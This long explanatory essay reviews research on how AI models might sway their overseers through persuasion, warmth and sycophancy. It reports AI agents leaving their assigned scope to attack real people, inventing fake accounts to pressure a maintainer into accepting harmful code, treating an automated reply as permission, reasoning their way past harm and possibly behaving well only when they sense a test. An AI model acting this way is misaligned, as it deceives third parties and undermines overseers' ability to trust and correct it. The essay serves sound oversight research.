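The resemblance to real oversight is weakest for access, because installing a puzzle app breaks no rules, while an operator who hands over a password may break several. It is closest for the quiz, where participants had money at stake and had been told that the advice might be unhelpful. They still did worse with Claude's misleading advice than they would have alone. A general warning that an AI may be wrong is evidently not enough protection, at least for members of the public answering questions outside their expertise.

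A trained evaluator has some advantages over ordinary chatbot users. In King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information*, Zhan's team suggests that chatbots are so new that people may not think to look for an ulterior motive. Looking for one is part of an evaluator's job. She also knows which facts she has to protect, and she can wait a day before deciding or ask a colleague to read the transcript. These advantages may not be enough, since the tax officials who changed their passwords for a stranger also had rules to follow.

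An evaluator or operator may also work with the same model for months, whereas the longest of these experiments lasted a week and most involved a single sitting. Over those months the model may fix her code and be right about most things. That could give her a better sense of when to doubt it, as catching Claude out did for the quiz takers, or it could make her stop checking. No experiment here lasted long enough, or involved enough real work, to show which is more likely.

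These figures may also differ for newer models, since every model the researchers name dates from early 2025 or before. In Zhan's experiment, the largest of the three models drew out the most personal information, partly because it asked several questions at once. Gausen also reports that persuasiveness rose with model size in a separate study of 77,000 people. A current model given the same instructions would probably do at least as well, unless its training had made it less willing to follow them.

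## Is it warmth that gives a model its influence?

A model could influence someone by being good company or by telling her things that change her mind. The week of texting gives some support to the first explanation. The quiz gives some support to the second, because Claude's messages were no warmer than the human ones.

If a model influences people mainly through facts and arguments, an evaluator watching for charm would be looking for the wrong thing. Gausen treats relationship-seeking and persuasion as separate capabilities, and researchers at AISI have helped run large trials of each.

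### A month with a friendlier model

Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a user to treat a model as a social partner. The model might joke, express feelings, claim to have had its own experiences or take an interest in how the user is doing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this behaviour by changing numbers inside Meta's open model Llama 3.1.

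A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples that paired a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. They used these to train a "steering vector", a list of numbers that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when the researchers add it at one of the layers, and less likely when they subtract it:

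steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

In the main trial, λ ranged from −1 for the coldest version to 1 for the friendliest, and 0 left the model as it was. The researchers steered the model instead of telling it to be friendly because a user can undo an instruction by asking the model to act more like a tool. In tests, requests like this had little effect on a steered model.

The trial randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five values of λ. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their own lives and feelings or about British politics. The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

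| What participants rated | Difference with the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling connected to it and understood | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Feeling sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Liking it | +5.4 |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 |
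| Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (could easily be chance) |

On average, people still saw the model as more of a tool than a friend, but the shift towards "friend" was one of the largest effects in the trial and had appeared by the end of the first week. Engagement and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, and the friendliest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and found that the typical 2025 release was about as friendly as their model at λ = 0.28, which is more than halfway to that peak.

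People's enjoyment and their attachment moved in different directions over the month. The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, and did so faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" without "liking", and 23% of participants came to want their model more while liking it less. An evaluator could honestly report that the novelty had worn off and still be reluctant to lose the model.

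None of these results shows a concession, because the researchers measured how people felt rather than what they would grant. The closest measure was a question about whether people had used the model's information or acted on its advice, which was part of the reliance score, and that score differed by less than three points. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% said goodbye, with no clear overall difference between the friendlier and colder versions.

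Kirk and colleagues did collect better evidence. Each week, participants and the model discussed a moral dilemma and whether the participant should give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those conversations could show whether people who become attached to a model are also more likely to comply with its requests, but the researchers left the results for a separate article.

Turning up the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more willing to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to agreement rather than warmth.

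### Praise, agreement and plain argument

The study of 77,000 people that Gausen mentioned, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It compared ways for a model to change people's political opinions. According to PsyPost, models were most convincing when they filled the conversation with statistics, facts and citations, which worked better than emotional appeals or reframing an issue in moral terms. The models also became less accurate as the researchers made them more persuasive.

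This result does not rule out an effect of rapport, because an emotional appeal is not the same as a friendly relationship. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested warmth more directly in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people about a planned flood barrier in an invented city and asked whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover its risks. Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which used the same prepared arguments with everyone to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. With one group, the assistant also used emojis and praise such as "Great question". With a second, it explained its points through analogies from each person's work or hobbies. A third group got both additions and a fourth got neither.

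The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone weakened the effect by about seven points out of 100, and so did the analogies alone. An assistant with both had about the same effect as the plain one. The assistant's style made no detectable difference to decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Everyone in the experiment talked to an assistant, so some of these people might have changed their minds without it.

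The experiment tested a superficial kind of warmth, emojis and praise, which is not much like a colleague remembering that an evaluator had a bad week and asking about it. People rated even the plain assistant's warmth above the middle of the scale. More worrying for evaluators, people who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant, even though they thought it less competent. This is only an association, but it suggests that familiarity with AI may not be much protection.

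Praise can also make a model's agreement look insincere. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a model that either came round to their opinion or kept to a balanced view, and either praised them or stayed neutral. Coming round to people's opinion made the model seem less authentic and lowered their trust if it also praised them, but had the opposite effect if it stayed neutral. An evaluator would probably notice if a model called all her questions brilliant, but she might just think well of one that calmly reached the same conclusions as she did.

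In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, 584 people explained what had persuaded them. Most mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness. But people can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and facts sound like a more respectable reason than charm. Some of the people who had not been persuaded mentioned a lack of trust, so trust may matter more for getting people to listen than for getting them to agree.

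A model might even lose influence by seeming more like a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with a language model. The researchers told some participants that it was a chatbot and others that it was a human. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to change a machine's mind. An evaluator has more reason to argue than these participants did, because challenging the model's answers is part of her job.

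### Models against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. The conversations usually lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or a model. They instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to rely on information.

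The human experts were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

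The table shows how far each group moved people towards its side, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Models limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
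| Models without these limits | about 13 |

Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

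Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims statistically explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The claims did not have to be true. The average number of accurate claims explained less of the variation (75%), and people who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

This is good evidence that the amount of information matters, but the number of claims was not the only thing that changed. Participants also felt less understood by the slower, briefer models and enjoyed talking to them less, so the limits reduced warmth too. Those ratings fell by six or seven points, while the ratings for strong arguments and for learning something fell by about 12.

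Two other results make warmth an unlikely explanation for the models' advantage. People found the slower, briefer models more human-like, yet those models persuaded them less. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so this comparison was not randomised.

### Opinions and actions

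An operator who grants access has to act, as well as be convinced. The fourth experiment came closer to this. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more. The claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective comes from dividing the second figure by the first, and this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between Claude and the canvassers is estimated more precisely, at 14.7p, with a plausible range of 11.3p to 18.1p.

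The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, which again suggests that information was responsible. But people also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The experiment did not vary warmth and information separately, so it can't separate their effects.

Some evidence also suggests that what changes people's opinions may not get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of models and conversation styles. The combinations that provided more information changed opinions more, but did not get more people to sign a petition (*r* = −0.15). With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4. Even so, the best way to change an operator's mind may not be the best way to get her approval.

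A post on the forum LessWrong reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots notes that surprisingly few studies have directly tested whether liking someone makes people more compliant. Regan's soft-drink experiment did, and it found only a weak effect.

### Why is there so little sign of this in the world?

If models can beat champion debaters, their influence should be visible outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that it isn't, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the models. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts the laboratory results but calls the set-ups contrived and points out that the donations were fractions of a pound. Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have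 had in the world, and guesses that models' overall ability is between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional.

One reason the effects might be hard to see is that they fade, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in a follow-up survey. In September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies rated them again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign that held one conversation with each voter in the spring would therefore have little effect on voters by the autumn.

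Another reason, which Tadepalli gives in his subtitle, is that AIs can out-debate people but "can't make you listen". Participants in an experiment are paid to read every message, but a voter can close the window.

One experiment outside the laboratory fits this explanation. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly used AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts were better at changing people's minds than about 98% of human users. They also posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. People come to this forum to hear opposing views, so the accounts did not have to get their attention first.

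### An overseer has to listen

An evaluator can't ignore what the model writes either, because reading it is her job, and an operator has to read a request before she can approve it. The need to win people's attention may explain why AI has had little visible effect on voters, but it doesn't protect overseers.

The fading of the effect doesn't protect an evaluator much either, because a model that persuades her to tick "pass" needs her to believe it only until she submits the form. If she takes longer to decide, it can make the same case again the next day. Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

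Other differences are in her favour. Participants lost nothing if they changed their minds about a policy, but an evaluator has to put her name to a report. She may also know more about the subject, though this could be less help than she expects. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the policy, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less. Finally, if a colleague disagrees with the model, the evaluator may well believe the colleague. Hackenburg et al. tested persuasion between strangers, and they suggest that the models' advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

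After three weeks, however, an evaluator is familiar with the model. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model had access to details of the person's life or to earlier conversations, and others had neither. How close people felt to the model, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated contact than on this personal information. So an evaluator could come to feel close to a model that has no record of their earlier conversations.

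Long contact also gives a model a track record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants received feedback showing whether an assistant had been helpful. An assistant that had been helpful persuaded these participants 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had been unhelpful. The difference came from the assistants' track records rather than their manner.

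It is often sensible to believe a source that has been right before, but a record in one area may not be relevant in another. An evaluator who has seen a model fix 50 bugs correctly has good reason to trust its next fix. She has learned much less about whether it is telling the truth about why it opened a file outside its folder.

### What warmth could win

A model that wants the evaluator to believe the file had a misleading label would probably do best to provide evidence, since this is a question of fact. If the evidence is true, a colleague who reads it should reach the same conclusion, so the belief passes the stranger test. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, and manipulation, which deceives them. But few people can inspect 37 claims in 14 minutes. If some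 of the claims are false, the model could win a concession without any rapport, and a colleague who read the same claims might make the same mistake.

Warmth more plausibly makes an evaluator lenient. The evaluator and her colleague could agree on every fact about the file and still disagree about whether to call the incident "minor" or "serious". More evidence might not settle the question, so her feelings about the model could influence her answer. Kirk and colleagues' participants saw the friendlier versions as more like a friend, and people often give friends the benefit of the doubt. But none of these experiments measured leniency, so this is an inference.

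Warmth might also encourage an evaluator to disclose more, but the evidence is mixed. Friendliness seemed to help in the chats about John but not in Zhan's experiment. Kirk and colleagues' friendlier versions made people only slightly more comfortable about sharing personal thoughts. Comfort was high across all versions, including the cold ones, averaging 68 out of 100, so an evaluator might talk freely to a model whatever its manner.

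Whether an operator grants an AI access probably depends on both the AI's warmth and its explanation of what the access is for. Claude's success with donations suggests that describing concrete benefits can get people to act. But an operator may also approve a request because refusing would feel unfriendly, and no experiment has yet separated these two reasons.

The evidence on attachment is most relevant to decisions about the model's own future. People attached to a model may not want to lose it, and some users of AI companions have been distressed when a company changed or withdrew the service. Kirk and colleagues also found that a month with the friendlier versions made people about five points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. A manager who believes this might postpone a model's retirement for the model's own sake. She might be right to hesitate if the model really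 were conscious, but the researchers strengthened the belief by increasing λ, which made the model friendlier and gave nobody new evidence that it could feel anything.

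## Have models tried to deceive people who could refuse them something?

In most experiments so far, researchers told the model whom to influence. But a few times since 2023, models working on other tasks have lied to people who could give them something they needed.

The best-known early case comes from a safety test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described when it released the model in 2023. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that it had a visual impairment. This excuse made an odd request seem ordinary, and the worker solved the puzzle.

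### The volunteer and the invented programmers

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could hack into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents left the exercise and took what AISI counted as 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

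The most serious case involved one Mythos 5 agent and a volunteer's software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and anyone can propose a change. The agent had wrongly concluded that the project offered a way into the simulated network. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, was a real person with no connection to the test. The agent could get what it wanted only if the maintainer said yes, which put the maintainer in a similar position to an operator or reviewer, though maintainers don't supervise the model.

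The agent invented a programmer and, under that name, proposed a change containing harmful code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the code and publicly warned the maintainer about it. The agent altered the code, claimed that the harmful part was an accidental leftover from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. A second invented person then joined the discussion, claiming to use the software, to have reviewed the change and to think it would help.

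Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and found that he had been right. The maintainer refused the change on security grounds.

The first account relied on a false story. The second added social pressure, which can work because people tend to give weight to what others seem to think. Demir's doubt is worrying for anyone who reviews a model's work, because he had read the code and understood it correctly, and two confident strangers still unsettled him. He recovered because he could run a test that didn't depend on what either of them said.

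The agent also wrote privately to the maintainer and another developer, trying to get them to open harmful files. In one run, GitHub suspended an agent's account, and the agent appealed the suspension. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm, but it warns that several cases came close, and that human vigilance prevented harm in those cases rather than any technical barrier.

AISI wrote in its technical report, quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, that it had never before seen a model deceive a real person so severely without being prompted to.

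### How much did the test itself contribute?

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet. Neither choice was unusual for a test of the most a model can do, but the public doesn't get these models in that form. In some runs, staff had also given the agents the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible without going beyond its intended scope. The wrong instructions can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some agents behaved the same way with the right ones.

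Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI explains that the instruction had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. The security expert Schneier read the published instructions and concludes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models found loopholes in them without breaking any rules. He compares the models to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

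Schneier's reading fits the July runs. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because in later tests, closing the loophole reduced this behaviour but did not always end it.

It is also unclear whether the agent believed the maintainer was real. Exercises like this one often include made-up characters. If the agent thought the maintainer was one of them, inventing a second programmer was more like a move in a game than an attempt to deceive a person. AISI found mixed evidence on this in its first analysis, so it investigated further.

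### What the model would say and what it would do

In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the situation in a simulation so that nothing the models did could reach a real person.

A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software regularly replaces the older text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent proposed its harmful change. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. In some trials they let the model continue its task, and in others they interrupted it to ask about the maintainer.

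With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the clarifications made no difference when it carried on with the task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack or at least prepared to in every run.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues understandably find this concerning, but the model did not attack in the other 22. A plain prohibition changed its behaviour far more than facts about the person it would harm.

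Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often kept attacking in situations where, if asked, they said a real person would suffer. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

These results suggest that when a model tells an evaluator it would be unacceptable to mislead a colleague to get a job done, its answer is weak evidence of what it would do halfway through a difficult task.

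The researchers also examined models' reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they judged clearly invalid, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5, for example, cited the fact that the maintainer used AI coding tools and invited contributions, though both are common among real programmers. It also sometimes argued that a properly designed exercise would never require an attack on an uninvolved person, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

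Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish a task. They had no access to details of the training, so this remains a hypothesis. Much of their evidence comes from the models' answers and chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it acts), which may not reflect what drove the models' behaviour. In one excerpt, Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was taking part in a discussion, but decided that the set-up was "presumably staged". In many other runs, the models attacked without mentioning possible harm.

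This kind of reasoning can mislead an overseer even if the model isn't trying to. Anthropic had its own earlier incident involving Mythos 5, and found that its monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. A person reviewing the same record could make the same mistake.

### Where AISI and Anthropic differ

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day, also examines the nine Mythos 5 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour severe. The two teams had discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

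The reason newer models behave better is disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives better training and awareness of being tested as the two possible explanations.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to get harmful code into an outsider's software. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

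But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were merely behaving well for the test. Anthropic presumably credits its training more, and both explanations could be partly right. Looking only at runs in which a newer model showed no suspicion would help, although a model might suspect a test without writing that down.

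If awareness of being tested is even part of the explanation, it matters all the more that evaluators don't let slip which session counts.

### GPT-6 Astra asks for permission

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI checked whether it would behave as Mythos 5 had. Language models simulated the whole scenario, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. When a security review correctly identified its code as harmful, the model disputed the finding in comments from fake accounts.

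Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 completed no attacks at all. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target on the internet.

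GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older OpenAI models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

An operator would want a model to ask for permission, and the request was not deceptive. But a busy operator might well send a reply like that without reading the question closely. She would think she had left the matter open, while the model would go ahead as if she had agreed.

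These simulations can't show how often the model would deceive real people. AISI based the scenarios on earlier incidents, so it is not surprising that the model's behaviour resembled them. In the October follow-up, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have believed, correctly, that there was nobody to deceive. Because language models played the maintainers, we can't use the share who accepted the harmful code to estimate how many people would.

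### A change that a maintainer did accept

A case from May 2026 suggests that some people would give in. It concerns Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system that relies heavily on volunteers. Kunal (2026), a software developer, gives a second-hand account in *Rogue AI Agent Wrecked Fedora's Installer*, based on reporting by the news site LWN.net and quotations from Adam Williamson, who works on quality testing for Fedora and alerted the project's mailing lists.

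According to Kunal, an AI agent worked for weeks under the name of a Fedora contributor. It took over bug reports, posted plausible but unhelpful replies and proposed changes to related software. The agent described one proposed change to the Fedora installer as a fix for a fault that stopped computers from starting, but the change seemed to have little to do with that fault.

Maintainers objected to the agent's incorrect changes, and each time it replied with more justifications. Williamson said these "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Fedora later withdrew the account's privileges and cleaned up after the agent. Kunal's title claims that the agent "wrecked" the installer, but the article describes only one merged change to it and no lasting damage.

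It is unclear whether this was deception. The agent may have been wrong about what its change did. Someone may also have directed it, since people who discussed the case suspected that an attacker had taken over the contributor's account, and nobody had confirmed a motive. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a model would choose to do, but better evidence about people, because a real maintainer accepted a change that had met with objections.

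The agent seems to have worn the maintainer down rather than won them over. In the debating experiments, models lost their advantage over the best human debaters when researchers limited how fast and how much the models could write. No such limit protects a volunteer, who might need an hour to check a confident technical explanation when the agent can write another in seconds.

### How much of this was rapport?

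Very little of it was. The table shows what each model was after and how it tried to get it.

| Case | What the model asked for | Method | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Help with a puzzle | False story | The worker helped |
| Mythos 5, July 2026 | Approval of harmful code | False story, then social pressure | The maintainer refused |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Approval of harmful code | False story and social pressure | Simulated maintainers sometimes accepted |
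| Fedora, May 2026 | Approval of a faulty change | Social pressure, possibly with a false story | A maintainer accepted |

The closest thing to rapport was in one of the July messages. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's article, which draws on AISI's technical report, an agent signed off in Danish when it wrote to a Danish-speaking maintainer. Like the shared birthday in the compliance experiments, the sign-off offered something in common and took almost no effort. But the message was part of an attack, and no relationship preceded it.

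None of these cases shows a model building rapport with an evaluator over time. This is only weak evidence that models wouldn't do so, because they had hardly any opportunity in these tests. AISI's agents worked on their own, and staff studied the records afterwards. The agents had no evaluator to talk to every day, and an evaluator's good opinion wouldn't have helped them finish the task. The Fedora agent had weeks to get to know people, but Kunal describes it arguing with them rather than befriending them.

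People have shown that the slower approach can work. In 2024, programmers discovered that someone had spent years earning trust on XZ Utils, a widely used piece of free software, before adding a backdoor into the computers that ran it. For most of that time, a suspicious colleague who checked the newcomer's latest contribution would probably have found useful work. Likewise, any single session with a model that was cultivating an evaluator might contain only a correct answer and a friendly remark, so a search for lies of the kind Mythos 5 told would find nothing.

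## How could rapport sway the people who test and run models?

Rapport can affect an overseer's decision even if the model isn't trying to build it. A person can grow fond of a system that has no aim beyond its next answer, and training can make a model pleasant to deal with even if nobody planned it. How much this matters depends on the overseer's job. A rater may see only one answer from a model, an evaluator may talk to it for weeks, and a manager may hardly talk to it at all.

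### Raters and the pull of agreement

AI companies hire people to score a model's answers and also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. The only concession a rater can make is to score an answer higher than it deserves. One generous score does little harm, but companies train their models on these scores, so a model can learn a preference that most raters share.

Many people prefer an AI that agrees with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled AIs. One affirmed the person's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, but all three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which AI they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the third or so expected by chance.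 People who chose the agreeable AI more often mentioned feeling understood and finding the conversation easy, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

In another of the team's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the agreeable AI or the neutral one. The agreeable AI made people feel more validated (*d* = 0.73) and better cared for (*d* = 0.54), but they did not rate its practical advice clearly higher (*d* = 0.07). A rater who has to judge which answer is more accurate might therefore resist the appeal of agreement, especially if she can check the answers.

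### How training can produce flattery without a plan

The usual way to train a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score a sample of the model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict those scores. The company then has the model write many more answers and adjusts it so that answers with a high predicted score become more likely. If people score agreeable answers slightly too high, the reward model will too, and training will make the model more agreeable, even if it has no wish to please anyone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of training could make people accept a model's wrong answers more often.

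Companies usually combine several scores. In this invented example, the total depends on the weight, *w*, that the company gives to users' approval:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × accuracy score + *w* × approval score

| Answer | Accuracy score | Approval score | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Training favours the candid answer until *w* reaches one third, and the flattering one after that. Someone at the company could cause this shift without wanting flattery by raising *w* above one third, perhaps to make the model more useful.

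Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o began to flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company started to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. More generally, Gausen warns that training on short-term preferences may select for features that look beneficial at first but harm users later.

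### Memory and sycophancy

Many chatbots now store notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that such notes had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers have since found that stored notes made sycophancy worse in most of the models they tested.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students ask a chatbot their ordinary questions for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice about personal conflicts, with and without a memory profile of each student. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the asker had done anything wrong. Profiles increased sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout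 or GPT-5.1. Llama did become more agreeable after made-up conversations unrelated to the student, so knowledge of the person can't fully explain the effect.

In *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models checked, but about 30% of answers still counted as sycophantic. The AI judge could still see the user's stored beliefs, so it may have counted some answers that matched them by coincidence.

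To look for the cause, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in *Recalling Too Well* in which a user expresses a plausible mistake about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a question that it would get wrong if it adopted the mistake. They gave the model either the whole earlier conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems had stored from it. They measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly with no history but got wrong in the same way as the user when it had the history.

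GPT-5.2 adopted the user's mistake on 5.7% of the moral questions when given the whole conversation and on 41.2% when given notes from a system called Mem0. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect on scientific and medical questions was much smaller, at 1.1% and 3.5% for GPT-5.2.

The notes seem to be the main problem, because they tend to keep what the user said and leave out the correction. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake. Storing the assistant's replies or summarising the whole conversation also reduced sycophancy.

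### The evaluator

An evaluator can hear her own guesses repeated back to her in the same way. Suppose she tells the model on Monday that a misleading label probably explains why it opened a file outside its assigned folder, and the model replies that it had other reasons too. If its memory keeps only her remark, the model may agree on Thursday that the label was to blame. She could take this as confirmation and rate the incident as minor in her report, even though neither tried to mislead the other.

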